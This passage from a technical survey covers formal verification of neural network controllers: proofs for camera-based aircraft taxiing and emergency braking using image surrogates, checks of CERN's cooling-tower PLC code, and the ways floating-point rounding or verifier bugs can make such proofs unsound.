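The monitors catch a deviation whatever its cause, so this approach needs no assumption about what the images look like. It does rely on the position estimates, the brakes and the predicted stopping distance, and two demonstrations in simulation give little evidence of how often those might fail. Cofer also asks whether engineers can always build monitors and a backup that are simpler to verify than the network itself. For taxiing they can, because GPS measures the same quantity as the camera. This kind of monitoring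 would be much harder for a task in which only the camera can detect the hazard.

Newer designs correct the steering instead of stopping the aircraft. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) restricts the commands with a safety shield that accounts for the network's errors using conformal prediction, the ranking method described for the racing car. Its version of the taxiing system has 15 states. *GUARDIAN* (2026) defends against an attacker who makes small changes to the images. Its safety filter combines a neural network verifier with the kind of reachability function that Lin and colleagues compute. In its taxiing example, an attack can push the aircraft out of the safe area if there is no filter.

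### Replacing the camera with a generative network

A proof about the whole loop requires a mathematical description of the images, and Katz and colleagues obtained one by training a network to produce them. This network, called an image surrogate, takes the aircraft's state and returns a picture of the runway as the camera might show it in that state.

The verified network is the small one from Julian and colleagues, which takes a grey image of 8 by 16 pixels. To produce this from a colour image of 200 by 360 pixels, the software crops out the sky and the aircraft's nose, converts the image to grey and divides it into 128 squares. It averages the 16 brightest pixels in each square, which preserves the white markings, and then shifts the brightness so that the whole image averages 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

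The small network does well in ordinary simulations. Julian and colleagues ran it 400 times under four kinds of cloud, starting up to 5 metres off the centreline. After 20 seconds, the aircraft was never much more than a metre from the centreline.

The surrogate began as a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two networks trained against each other: a generator that produces images and a discriminator that learns to distinguish them from the training images. Besides the state, the generator receives two latent variables, z₁ and z₂, which account for differences between images taken from the same state, such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view. The training data were 10,000 X-Plane images from a 200-metre stretch of one runway.

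This generator had a structure that most verifiers could not handle. The researchers therefore distilled it, which means that they trained a simpler network, with four hidden layers of 256 ReLU neurons, to reproduce its images. Connecting the distilled generator G to the taxiing network N gives a single network with four inputs instead of 128:

estimates of p and θ = N(G(p, θ, z₁, z₂))

The camera is no longer part of the problem, so the methods for networks that receive the state directly apply. Katz and colleagues used a grid, as in the HorizontalCAS study. They divided positions from −11 to 11 metres and headings from −30 to 30 degrees into 128 parts each, giving 16,384 cells of about 17 centimetres by half a degree. The steering bounds for a cell cover every state in it and every allowed value of the latent variables. The researchers worked backwards from the runway's edges, 10 metres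 either side of the centreline, to find which cells might lead off the runway, and forwards to find where the aircraft ends up.

The aircraft provably stays on the runway if it starts anywhere on it with a reasonably small heading error. Katz and colleagues showed this result on a map and gave no percentage, but a later study that repeated the analysis in a slightly different form verified 90% of the cells. Many of the other cells are probably unsafe. For example, an aircraft half a metre from the edge and pointing 30 degrees outwards crosses it in about 0.2 seconds, before it has time to turn.

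The researchers also proved that the aircraft approaches the centre of the runway. For any starting position on the runway and any starting heading within 10 degrees of straight, the reachable set shrinks to a small region around the centreline and stops changing after 16 seconds, so the aircraft stays there indefinitely. This result does not quite match Boeing's requirement, which sets a limit of 1.5 metres.

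*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) reduced the over-approximation. The original method bounds the steering angle for a whole cell without tracking which state produced which angle, much like the interval arithmetic in the small loop worked by hand. It also rounds the result up to whole cells after every run of the controller. Cai and colleagues analyse the generator, the network and the plant together, and can follow two control periods before rounding.

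| Method | Cells in the final region | Time until the region stops changing |
|---|---|---|
| Original method, repeated | 661 | 22 seconds |
| Combined analysis, one period at a time | 383 | 22 seconds |
| Combined analysis, two periods at a time | 240 | 26 seconds |

Analysing two periods at a time took about 3,950 machine-hours, compared with 51 for one. But when the cells were twice as wide and twice as high, only the two-period method could prove that the aircraft stays on the runway.

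All these proofs cover only the images the generator can produce, but they cover every one of them, in any order, which is far more than a simulation could test. Katz and colleagues leave other weather and times of day to future work, so the proofs do not rule out the early-morning failures that VerifAI found in Boeing's network. They also restricted the latent variables to between −0.8 and 0.8, because the generator often produced flawed images near the ends of the original range from −1 to 1. This is reasonable if a camera would never record images like the flawed ones, but it also shows that the researchers choose which images the proof covers.

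### Steering faster than once a second

The proofs assume that the controller runs once a second. A faster controller should steer better, but this method makes it look worse. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, measured the share of cells from which they could show that the aircraft stays on the runway:

| Controller runs | Share of cells |
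|---|---|
| Once a second | 90% |
| Twice a second | 89% |
| 10 times a second | 76% |
| 100 times a second | 0% |
| Continuously, with the new method | 84% |
| Continuously, with a wider error band | 83% |

The grid causes the drop. An aircraft pointing 10 degrees off the centreline moves sideways by less than a centimetre in a hundredth of a second, but each grid cell is 17 centimetres wide. If the computed set touches a new cell, the whole cell counts as reachable. This rounding happens a hundred times a second, so the set spreads far beyond the states the aircraft could reach.

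The new method avoids rounding after every run of the controller by replacing the network with a simple formula in each cell. Near a given cell, the steering angle is

φ = a₁p + a₂θ + b + e

where the researchers fit a₁, a₂ and b to samples of the network's output, and e is an error that can take any value within a band. The formula has to hold wherever the aircraft might go during a time step, so they simulate runs from the cell and fit the formula over a somewhat larger region than those runs cover. The tool CORA can then follow the aircraft with continuous steering for the whole step, and the result is rounded to cells only at the end.

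For this to be a proof, the error band must contain the network's true output everywhere in the region, and samples can't establish that. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues therefore used two network verifiers to check the bands. For about 80% of the cells, the verifiers could neither confirm nor refute the band, and most of these queries still timed out when one of the tools had 12 hours for each. Most of the remaining checks succeeded, but a few found outputs about 5% outside the band. The researchers then widened every band by 10%, which gave the results in the last row of the table. The 83% is therefore a plausible estimate but not yet proven. It also relies on the same generator and the same assumption about images as before.

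### How well the surrogate matches the images

A proof that uses a surrogate applies to the aircraft only to the extent that the generated images match the camera's. Katz and colleagues measured this match by finding the closest image the generator could produce to each training image. Even in the worst case, the only visible difference was a slight shift in the angle of the runway's edge line. But this test used the images the generator was trained on, so it doesn't show how well the generator can match new ones.

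In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) compared surrogates on 1,002 taxiing images that they had kept out of their own training data. They built a new kind of renderer that learns directly from pairs of states and images, without a discriminator. In the table, pixel error is the root mean square difference in brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1. Structural similarity compares patterns instead of single pixels, and equals 1 for identical images.

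| Surrogate | Parameters | Pixel error | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original type of GAN, retrained | 2,760,000 | 0.0414 | 0.855 |
| Distilled generator, used in the proofs | 232,000 | 0.0407 | 0.849 |
| New renderer, small | 50,000 | 0.0368 | 0.867 |
| New renderer, medium | 136,000 | 0.0330 | 0.898 |
| New renderer, large | 231,000 | 0.0320 | 0.904 |

The smallest renderer matched the images better than a GAN with 55 times as many parameters, which is useful because smaller networks are usually easier to verify. The distilled generator did worse even though its training data included the test images.

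The comparison favours the new renderer because its training minimised pixel differences and rewarded structural similarity, which is close to what the test measures, while a GAN learns to produce a convincing variety of images. The test also used only one image per state from each GAN, with its latent variables set to zero, although a proof covers all the images the GAN can produce. A surrogate can match the average image very well and still never produce a rare one, such as an image with a skid mark across the centreline.

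Whether errors of this size matter depends on where they fall in the image. Julian and colleagues used the verifier Marabou to find the small changes to each image that would mislead the small network most. When each pixel could change by up to 0.028, their search found a sequence of 26 altered images that steers the aircraft off the runway. When the limit was 0.04, 11 images were enough. They found no such sequence when the limit was 0.027.

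The pixel errors in the table are all larger than 0.028, so a small average error is not enough to carry a proof over from the surrogate to the simulator's images, let alone to a real camera's. These errors don't show that the proofs are wrong, because Julian and colleagues chose the most harmful changes and used a different steering formula, and the surrogate's errors will rarely line up in the same way.

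Akinwande and colleagues say that they have no formal guarantee that their renderer matches the camera it replaces, and all their images come from simulators. They tried their verification procedure on emergency braking instead of repeating the taxiing proof with the new renderer.

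## Verifying automatic emergency braking from camera images

Emergency braking is harder to verify than taxiing. The taxiing proofs cover a network of 32 neurons that reads 128-pixel images, while the braking network reads 1,024-pixel images and has convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image and are standard in computer vision. In both cases, researchers replace the camera with an image surrogate, a network that generates an image from the state.

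### A car and a stationary obstacle

Cai and Koutsoukos built the system in the driving simulator CARLA to test a detector for unfamiliar images (*Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, 2020). One network uses a camera image to estimate the distance to the obstacle. Another, trained by reinforcement learning, uses this estimate and the car's true speed to control the brakes.

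Cai and colleagues turned the system into a verification benchmark. The images are 32 by 32 pixels, and the controller runs 20 times a second. The state consists of the distance d to a stopped vehicle and the car's speed v:

- d(t+1) = d(t) − 0.05 · v(t)
- v(t+1) = v(t) − 0.05 · (2.53 + 5.40 · u(t))

Here u is the braking command, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). Distances are in metres and speeds in metres per second. The car decelerates at 2.53 metres per second squared even with the brakes off, far faster than a real car does when coasting.

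The starting distances run from 0 to 60 metres and the speeds from 0 to 30 metres per second. A grid divides this region into 10,000 cells, each 0.6 metres by 0.3 metres per second. The car must stop before the distance reaches zero.

The later study of this benchmark sets a time limit of 238 control periods, or 11.9 seconds. The limit does not weaken the requirement, because a car starting at 30 metres per second stops within that time even if it never brakes. But the requirement allows needless braking, so a network that always braked fully would meet it as well as any controller could.

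### Joining several control periods into one network

As in their taxiing analysis, Cai and colleagues treat the surrogate, the controller and the plant together, which they call composition. Here the plant becomes an extra layer at the end of the network. This gives a single function F, and a verifier bounds the next state directly:

x(t+1) = F(x(t), z(t))

The vector z holds the surrogate's four latent variables, which can change in every control period.

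Composition was easier here than for taxiing because the braking equations are linear. The taxiing equations contain a tangent, which can become infinite when the verifier's first, rough bound on the steering angle is too wide. Cai and colleagues therefore used exact star sets for taxiing. They could not do the same for braking because the network is too large and not all of its neurons are ReLUs.

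Unrolling chains several copies of F together. For three control periods, the verifier analyses

x(t+3) = F(F(F(x(t), z(t)), z(t+1)), z(t+2))

as one large network, and rounds the result up to whole grid cells only at the end. It also has to compute the sets after one and two periods, so that it doesn't miss a collision in between.

As with the fast taxiing controllers, rounding causes most of the imprecision. In the slowest and most distant cell, the car is about 60 metres away and moving at no more than 0.3 metres per second. The car moves at most 1.5 centimetres in one control period, but rounding can bring its computed position up to 60 centimetres closer to the obstacle. Light braking doesn't reduce the speed enough to leave the slowest row of cells, so rounding resets the computed speed to 0.3 metres per second. After enough repetitions, the computed set reaches the obstacle, although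 the real car would stop almost at once.

| Periods analysed together | Cells verified |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 384 |
| 3 | 2,669 |

Simulations found a collision in 3,463 other cells, which left 3,868 unresolved. With more than three periods, the combined network was too large to analyse in practice. The three-period analysis took 374 GPU-hours, although the paper's appendix gives this figure for a controller that runs at 10 hertz instead of 20.

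Running the controller less often made verification much easier, and it had also helped for taxiing. At 10 hertz, 7.4% of the cells remained unresolved, and at 5 hertz only 3.5% did. The slower controllers performed slightly worse, as the number of cells with a collision in simulation rose by 1.7% at 10 hertz and 4.4% at 5 hertz.

### Resolving every cell

In September 2026, Akinwande and colleagues resolved the whole benchmark with the same surrogate. Their procedure applies a series of analyses to each cell:

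1. **Falsification** simulates at least 5,000 random starts and images per cell. It repeats any run that ends in a collision with more precise arithmetic. One confirmed collision is enough to mark the whole cell as falsified.
2. **Forward analysis** follows a box of distances and speeds from one control period to the next, without rounding it to grid cells. A cell is verified if the highest possible speed falls to zero while the lowest possible distance is still positive.
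3. **Refinement** adjusts the straight lines that bound each neuron and cuts the cell into as many as 36 pieces, or 144 for three difficult cells.
4. **Symbolic analysis** bounds several control periods at once, much like unrolling.
5. **Backward analysis** works back from the collision to meet the forward sets, as FABRIC, the earlier method by Akinwande and colleagues, does for plants without a camera.

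| Analysis | Verified | Falsified |
|---|---|---|
| Falsification | – | 3,464 |
| Forward analysis | 2,208 | – |
| Refinement | 551 | – |
| Symbolic analysis | 3 | – |
| Backward analysis | 3,774 | – |
| Total | 6,536 | 3,464 |

Every cell was resolved. The work took 1,043 GPU-hours, about 880 of them on the last fifth of the cells. The researchers compared results at two levels of precision to look for rounding errors in the software that computes the bounds, but they don't claim that the result is sound against such errors.

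### Why backward analysis did most of the work

Akinwande and colleagues explain that a forward set has to be carried over the whole run and becomes less accurate as it grows, whereas the backward calculation can be tighter for some problems. Judging by the numbers, another, simpler reason seems to be that many of these cells are safe whatever the network does.

A car moving at speed v and slowing at a constant rate a stops after a distance of v²/(2a). With the brakes off, a is 2.53, so the car needs v²/5.06 metres. At 10 metres per second that is 19.8 metres, so a car that starts further away will stop in time even if the network never brakes. A backward calculation can establish this without analysing any images, by allowing every command from 0 to 1.

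*Closing the Loop*, the companion study by Akinwande and colleagues, applied this argument to the 3,868 cells that Cai and colleagues had left unresolved, and settled 1,105 of them. Adding the 2,669 cells already verified gives 3,774, the number credited to backward analysis. Applying the benchmark's equations to the whole grid gives 3,776 cells that are safe without braking. Rounding in the published constants could explain the difference of two.

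Essentially all of the 2,669 cells that Cai and colleagues verified at 20 hertz were therefore safe regardless of the network. Their result at 10 hertz is more informative about the network, because it covers 5,739 cells, and the safety of nearly 2,000 of those must depend on what the network does.

### The falsified third

A similar calculation shows how many collisions no controller could have prevented. The appendix by Akinwande and colleagues defines the unsafe states as d ≤ 0, so a collision means reaching the obstacle, with no extra safety margin. Full braking slows the car by 2.53 + 5.40 = 7.93 metres per second squared, so it needs

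v² / (2 · 7.93) = v² / 15.86 metres

At 10 metres per second this is 6.3 metres, and at 30 it is 56.7. Any start closer than this ends in a collision even if the car brakes fully from the first moment. Integrating over all speeds from 0 to 30 gives the share of the starting region that is lost:

30³ / (3 · 15.86) / (60 · 30) = 0.315

A crash is therefore unavoidable from about 31.5% of the region, and the procedure falsified 34.6% of the cells. The true gap between these shares is even smaller, for two reasons. The benchmark moves the car at its old speed throughout each control period, which lengthens the stopping distance by up to 0.75 metres and raises the unavoidable share to about 32%. A cell also counts as falsified even if a crash is unavoidable from only one corner of it.

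Checking each cell against full braking and no braking separates the results into five groups:

| Outcome | Cells |
|---|---|
| The car stops even without braking | 3,774 |
| The network provably stops the car in time | 2,762 |
| The network fails from at least one start, but full braking would work from all of them | about 145 |
| Full braking works from some starts and not from others | about 195 |
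| No controller can avoid a collision | about 3,125 |

The network's behaviour clearly decides the outcome in only about 2,900 cells (the second and third rows of the table), and it is proved safe in about 95% of them. That figure describes the controller more usefully than "65% verified and 35% falsified", which mostly reflects how the researchers chose the starting region.

### Separating impossible starts from controller faults

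Researchers can make this separation before they analyse the network. This is easy for braking, because full braking is always the best command for avoiding the obstacle. They can simulate full braking from the most dangerous corner of each cell, where the distance is shortest and the speed highest. If the car still stops in time, any collision in that cell is due to the controller. The best command is harder to find for a plant that can also steer, but even a simple emergency manoeuvre that avoids the collision shows that it was avoidable from that start.

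*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "mixed" cells, which contain both safe and unsafe starts, from "loose" cells, where every start has the same outcome but the computed set is too large to prove it. No method can verify a mixed cell as a whole, however precise it is, so mixed cells need to be split along the boundary between safe and unsafe starts. The mixed cells are cut where 1,000 simulations that take little compute suggest the boundary lies. Loose cells are cut along whichever variable most changes the controller's commands during a simulated run.

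They tried this on their own braking system, in which brake strength and coasting deceleration vary as well as distance and speed. The car must also end up within 3.5 metres of the vehicle ahead, which rules out excessive caution. The best method left 56% of the starting region unresolved after 800 seconds on a processor. In tests on smaller sets of starting conditions, the surrogate and the image network together caused 78% of the over-approximation on average, and the car's equations caused the rest.

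For the remaining falsified cells, researchers can rerun the collisions with the true distance in place of the network's estimate. This would show whether the image network or the braking controller was responsible, as the same method did for Boeing's taxiing system.

Even when a collision is unavoidable, the controller affects how severe it is. A car travelling at 20 metres per second, 15 metres from the obstacle, hits it at 12.7 metres per second with full braking and at 18 without braking. The benchmark records both outcomes simply as falsified. *Road to safe autonomy with data and formal reasoning* (2017), a study of emergency braking with two or three vehicles, also computed the severity of accidents in its unsafe scenarios. Reporting the impact speed for this benchmark would show whether a network brakes as hard as it should when it can't stop in time.

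### Colour images and attention layers

The benchmark also has a colour version, in which both the surrogate and the image network use attention. An attention layer lets every part of an image influence every other part, with weights computed from the image. Its output is hard to bound because the verifier has to multiply uncertain quantities together.

Cai and colleagues could analyse this version only at 10 hertz, where it took about 3,600 machine-hours and left 7.8% of the cells unresolved. At 20 hertz, Akinwande and colleagues found that the problem did not fit in the 80 gigabytes of memory on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor. They replaced the surrogate with their new renderer, which has 29,000 parameters instead of 3.86 million, and replaced the image network with attention with a convolutional one.

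With these changes, the procedure verified 4,677 cells and falsified 3,498 in 550 GPU-hours, resolving over 80% of the region. Of the 1,825 unresolved cells, 1,822 had not yet been analysed. The researchers estimate that finishing the analysis would take about 3,600 GPU-hours in total. Backward analysis again verified most of the safe cells, 4,216 in all. This time the safety of at least 440 of those must depend on the network, since only about 3,776 cells are safe without braking.

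They also measured what attention costs by giving three image networks the same renderer and a budget of 10 GPU-hours each:

| Image network | Parameters | Cells verified | Average distance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 0.38 m |
| Small, with attention | 112,000 | 55 | 0.38 m |
| Original size, with attention | 1,730,000 | 10 | 0.17 m |

At similar size and accuracy, attention roughly doubled the verification time per cell, from about 5 minutes to 11. The network of the original size took almost an hour per cell but was more than twice as accurate. An engineer who chooses the convolutional network to shorten verification therefore gets less accurate distance estimates. Whether this makes the car less safe depends on where the errors occur, which an average doesn't show.

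### What the surrogate leaves out

The fully resolved benchmark uses the older grey surrogate, which matches the simulator poorly. On 2,487 new CARLA images, its structural similarity was 0.449, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.823 for the colour renderer and 0.85 for the generator in the taxiing proofs. It reproduced the scene's average brightness but lost most of its structure. Some of this mismatch may arise because the new scenes differ from those used in training, but this can't be checked because the training data are not public.

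The grey surrogate also produces little variety in these proofs. Cai and colleagues say its four latent variables follow a standard normal distribution, but the verification restricts each one to between −0.01 and 0.01. A standard normal variable falls in that range less than 1% of the time, so the proofs probably cover little more than one image per distance.

The latent variable in the colour renderer represents the height of the sun, from the horizon to directly overhead. The proof allows this height to change 20 times a second, so it covers every fixed height as well as changes faster than the sun's real movement. The proof does not cover rain, though Cai and Koutsoukos had shown in 2020 that heavier rain could cause large distance errors and collisions in this kind of system. Their detector flagged the unfamiliar images within a second, during which a car at 30 metres per second travels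 up to 30 metres.

As with taxiing, no formal guarantee links the surrogate to a real camera. Geng and colleagues suggest a statistical bound on how far the car's path with the surrogate can differ from its path with the real camera, but they leave this to future work.

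## Checking the code that runs on the plant at CERN's cooling towers

The braking proofs, like most earlier ones, analyse a network as its training software saved it. A plant's control computer runs a program made from that network. Translating the network into another programming language can introduce errors, as can running it on hardware that rounds numbers differently. In their cooling-tower study, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues analysed the program itself. To their knowledge, nobody had tried this before with a neural network on an industrial control computer.

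### The towers and the network

The towers cool water for the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's 27-kilometre particle accelerator. Nozzles at the top of a tower spray hot water downwards while air enters at the bottom and carries the heat away. Several towers drain into a shared basin, which supplies chillers, cryogenic equipment and air handling units. A tower has three modes. In ventilation mode a fan drives the air, in showering mode the fan is off and the air rises naturally, and in bypass mode the water skips the spray.

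The controller has to choose a mode and a fan speed that keep the outlet water within strict temperature limits and use as little energy as possible. A predictive controller can do this, but it needs more memory and computing power than a programmable logic controller (PLC) offers, so the engineers trained a neural network to imitate the predictive controller. A PLC is a rugged industrial computer that repeatedly reads its sensors, runs its program and sets its actuators. CERN has more than 3,000 of them, according to Fernández Adiego's slides, *Formal verification of critical PLC programs and neural network controllers at CERN*.

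The network's inputs are the water's supply and outlet temperatures and the wet-bulb temperature, which is the lowest temperature that evaporation can cool water to in the surrounding air. It has four hidden layers of eight ReLU neurons. One output is the fan speed. The others are scores s₁, s₂ and s₃ for the modes, and a softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1:

e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + e^(s₃))

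The engineers trained the network in Python, and software translated it into the language of a Siemens PLC.

### Six properties, and when a counterexample is good news

| Property | What a counterexample shows | Found? |
|---|---|---|
| No input selects a given mode | The mode is reachable, as it should be | Yes |
| No input gives a fan speed in a given range | The range is reachable | Yes |
| In ventilation mode, the fan runs at 60% to 100% | A fault | Yes |
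| If all temperatures rise, ventilation mode stays on | A fault | Yes |
| No softmax output is negative | An arithmetic overflow | No |
| A slight change in the inputs does not change the mode | Where one mode gives way to another | Yes |

The first two properties state that certain behaviour cannot be reached, so the engineers generally want a counterexample showing that it can. The second property covers four ranges of fan speed, and a counterexample is welcome in only some of them. The fan should be off in showering mode and at 60% or more in ventilation mode, so a speed between 20% and 60% has no obvious use.

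The last property fails for any controller that uses more than one mode, because the controller has to switch somewhere. A control engineer can still use the counterexamples to check whether the boundaries between modes are in sensible places.

The formulas printed in the paper contain several inconsistencies. A fan speed of 60% appears as 0.6 in one formula, while 20% appears as 20 in another. If the output is a fraction, every normal speed falls in the range from 0 to 20, and the higher ranges look unreachable. The fan-speed rule uses 0 for ventilation mode, but the rule about rising temperatures uses 2. Under the first numbering, the temperature rule would require bypass mode on hot days, and a correct choice of ventilation would count as a fault. The fan-speed rule also lacks the NOT that the other rules have. These may be misprints that were not in the files the researchers ran.

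The overflow check also has a gap. In standard floating-point arithmetic, an exponential that is too large becomes infinity, and infinity divided by infinity gives the special value "not a number". That value isn't negative, so the check passes even though the result is useless. In single precision, this happens once a score exceeds about 88. Requiring each output to be at least 0 would catch the error, because that comparison is false for "not a number".

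### Four methods on one small network

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues applied four methods to these properties:

- **PLCverif** is CERN's own tool for PLC programs. It translates the controller code into a map of its steps and branches, simplifies the map, and passes it to a model checker, in this case one called CBMC. The researchers had it unroll the network's loops nine times, and the PLC's main loop twice so that it could compare consecutive cycles.
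- **Z3** is a general-purpose SMT solver. The researchers unrolled the loops and rewrote the network as formulas.
- **nnenum** is a verifier designed for ReLU networks.
- **Exhaustive testing** runs the network on every possible input and checks all the properties each time.

The first two rows of the next table give averages, because those properties consist of three and four separate checks. A dash means that the tool could not handle the property.

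| Property | PLCverif | Z3 | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modes reachable | 4,932 s | 454 s | under 1 s |
| Fan speeds reachable | 6,162 s | 1,741 s | under 1 s |
| Fan speed in ventilation mode | 2,469 s | 1,049 s | – |
| Rising temperatures | 144 s | 727 s | under 1 s |
| Softmax overflow | 11 s | – | – |
| Slight changes | 3,517 s | 2,820 s | – |

The individual checks add up to nearly 13 hours for PLCverif and about 3.6 hours for Z3. Exhaustive testing took 288 seconds for everything.

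Testing did so well because there were very few input combinations to test. The three temperatures range from 20 to 25, 23 to 27 and 8 to 21 °C, and the researchers allowed one decimal place. That gives 51, 41 and 131 values, or 273,921 combinations. If each input could take any 16-bit integer value, there would be about 280 trillion combinations, and testing them at the same speed would take roughly 9,000 years.

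A fourth input with a similar range would multiply the time by between 41 and 131. The test would then take 3 to 10 hours and would no longer be faster than the other methods. With a fifth input, it would take between six days and two months. The researchers' test program was slow, at about a millisecond per combination of input values for a network with a few hundred weights. Faster code would shorten the test, but each added input would still multiply the time. The size of the network matters much less for testing, whereas PLCverif and Z3 slow down as the network becomes more complex.

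Testing every input amounts to a proof, but only for temperatures with one decimal place. As with the rounded inputs of the aircraft networks, the proof applies to the plant if the controller rounds its measurements the same way before running the network. PLCverif used the same rounded inputs, while nnenum treats each temperature as a real number and so also covers all the values in between.

### What the fastest tool required

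The researchers had to change the network considerably before nnenum could analyse it. They copied the weights out of the PLC code by hand and converted them to a standard format. They also removed the softmax, which nnenum doesn't support. Removing it doesn't change which mode has the highest score, but it rules out the overflow check. Because nnenum accepts only one output, they split the network into one for the mode choice and one for the fan speed, so they could no longer check properties that involve both. Two other network verifiers, VeriNet and alpha-beta-CROWN, did not work because of compatibility and reproducibility problems.

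PLCverif required none of this. Fink and colleagues point out in their 2025 review that checking the final code can reveal bugs introduced during translation, which a check of the design would miss. If someone made a mistake copying the weights for nnenum, the tool would verify a different network.

The most important finding was that the network can break the fan-speed rule by selecting ventilation mode with a speed outside the permitted range. To see whether the fault was real, the researchers loaded the original PLC code into Siemens' simulator. The simulated controller produced the same fault when they set the three temperatures to the values in the counterexample.

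The paper is inconsistent about which tool found this counterexample. The text names nnenum, but the results table lists the property as one that nnenum could not check, which is consistent with the property involving both outputs. PLCverif is the more likely source, since the researchers say they replayed its counterexamples in this way. Either way, the fault is real, because the replay used the controller's own code.

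An engineer could remove this fault without retraining the network by adding a line of code that keeps the speed between 60% and 100% in ventilation mode. The rule would then hold whatever the network computes. None of the six properties covers whether the water would stay within its temperature limits. The researchers did not model the towers, so they did not verify any closed-loop properties. They planned to use the counterexamples to find a better network.

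### What CERN has done since

CERN does not appear to have published a closed-loop proof for the towers since 2023, or to have announced that the network is in use. In the 2025 talk *Application of formal methods to critical control systems at CERN*, Fernández Adiego still listed neural networks as a future extension of CERN's work on PLC programs.

CERN's cooling engineers have found another way around the PLC's limits, which is to run the controller on a server. In *Energy-Optimal Predictive Controller for Chiller-Based Cooling Plants of Accelerator Facilities*, Monteiro, Bunijevac and colleagues describe a predictive controller for a chilled-water plant. Every 30 minutes it chooses which chillers to use, and every 5 minutes it updates the temperature settings. The PLC keeps the old rule-based program and falls back on it if the server or the connection fails. In simulation, the new controller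 used about 11% less electricity over six months of 2024. The team planned to have it in operation by the end of 2025.

Water temperatures change slowly enough for an optimiser on a server to compute commands in time, so the main reason for replacing the optimiser with a neural network doesn't apply. Neural networks model the chillers and the equipment being cooled, but they don't compute the commands. Bunijevac's *NN-based MPC for energy efficient HVAC systems for CERN accelerators* uses networks in the same role for air handling. Its first simulations suggested savings of 77%, a figure described in the slides as too optimistic. A predictive controller was already running one air handling unit at CERN in 2023, according to CERN's *Virtual Commissioning for Advanced Control* (2023).

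*Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues, 2026), CERN's next study of a network's reliability, examines a network that helps operators align bent crystals in the collider. The study does not attempt a proof. The crystals steer stray particles into an absorber and work only at very precise angles. As a crystal rotates, two sensors record radiation, and the network uses a stretch of these signals to classify the crystal as aligned or not.

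The software first rescales each stretch of signal using that stretch's average and standard deviation. Most verifiers would need special extensions to handle this step, because it involves a square root and division by a quantity that depends on the input. The researchers instead used attacks, programs that search for a small change in the signal that alters the network's answer.

The tests allowed changes of up to 12% of each signal's standard deviation. One attack library failed to change the network's answer for 79.4% of the 296 test signals, and another failed for 83.8%. The second evidently missed some successful attacks that the first found, and both may have missed others. Further training on altered signals raised the 79.4% figure to 86.2%.

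When an attack altered the rescaled signals and ignored the rescaling step, only 9.5% of the answers appeared stable. But the real software could never produce many of the altered inputs. When the researchers ran the results through the complete software, 76.7% of the answers were stable. As with the cooling towers, they had to replay the failures on the real program to find out which were genuine.

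### When the program rounds differently from the proof

Replaying a counterexample shows whether it is a false alarm, but this check can't catch an incorrect proof, which gives no counterexample to replay. Rounding is one reason a proof may not hold for the deployed program.

Computers store most non-integers in floating-point form, with about 7 significant digits in single precision and 16 in double. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give a simple example:

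2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴

The exact answer is 1, and double precision also gives 1. Single precision gives 0 because it cannot store 2²⁴ + 1 and drops the 1. The order of operations can also matter. In double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1.

ONNX, the usual file format for networks, does not specify the order of these operations. Cordeiro and colleagues list other reasons why the same network can give different results on different computers. Parallel processors may add numbers in a different order each time, software may switch between algorithms to save time, and mathematical libraries round functions such as the exponential differently.

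Someone could exploit this to hide dangerous behaviour from a verifier. Suppose an attacker builds a controller whose command is

u = N(x) + 100 · (1 − s), with s = 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴

In exact arithmetic, s is 1, so the last term disappears and a verifier checks only the harmless network N. But on a controller that uses single precision, s is 0 and every command is too high by 100.

Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the numerical precision or the order of operations used to run them, and change their behaviour accordingly. These networks misled every verifier the team tested. The verifiers correctly bounded the exact result and allowed for their own rounding errors, but the deployed program does not compute the exact result. Running a verifier with exact arithmetic would therefore not help.

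Two studies from 2021 had found related weaknesses. Jia and Rinard searched for inputs on which a floating-point program breaks a property a verifier has proved for the exact network. According to Szász and colleagues, Jia and Rinard's attack works only if the verifier and the program use different precision. Zombori and colleagues hid a backdoor by exploiting rounding errors in the verifier's mixed-integer solver.

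An attacker needs control over the network and detailed knowledge of the hardware. In a small network that engineers trained themselves, rounding usually changes only the last few digits, which matters when the result is very close to a limit. The engineers can compute an upper bound on the rounding error and prove the property with at least that much to spare, for example by proving a fan speed of 60.1% instead of 60%. This also protects against hidden behaviour, because a valid bound for the network above would have to be at least 100.

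Another option is to verify the program's own arithmetic, as PLCverif does. This is easier because the PLC code adds its terms one at a time in a fixed order. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) also works on program code, but Cordeiro and colleagues say that the size and complexity of neural network code make it difficult for existing software verifiers to handle. Integer and fixed-point networks avoid the dependence on the order of addition, and their rounding errors are easier to bound, but most mainstream verifiers assume real numbers.

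CERN's network has so few possible inputs that engineers could also run the exhaustive test on the controller itself. If each run took 10 milliseconds, testing all 273,921 inputs would take about 46 minutes. The result would not depend on a verifier or a model of the arithmetic.

### Bugs in the verifiers

A verifier can also report "safe" because of an ordinary programming mistake. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a case from the 2023 network verification competition. The Marabou team reported that it had verified every instance of one benchmark, but the result was later found to be unsound because of a problem in how Marabou used an external solver. No other participant had found a counterexample, so comparing the tools' answers could not reveal the mistake. Marabou was also used for the antibiotic-dosing proof and the spacecraft-docking certificates, although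 nothing suggests that this bug affected either.

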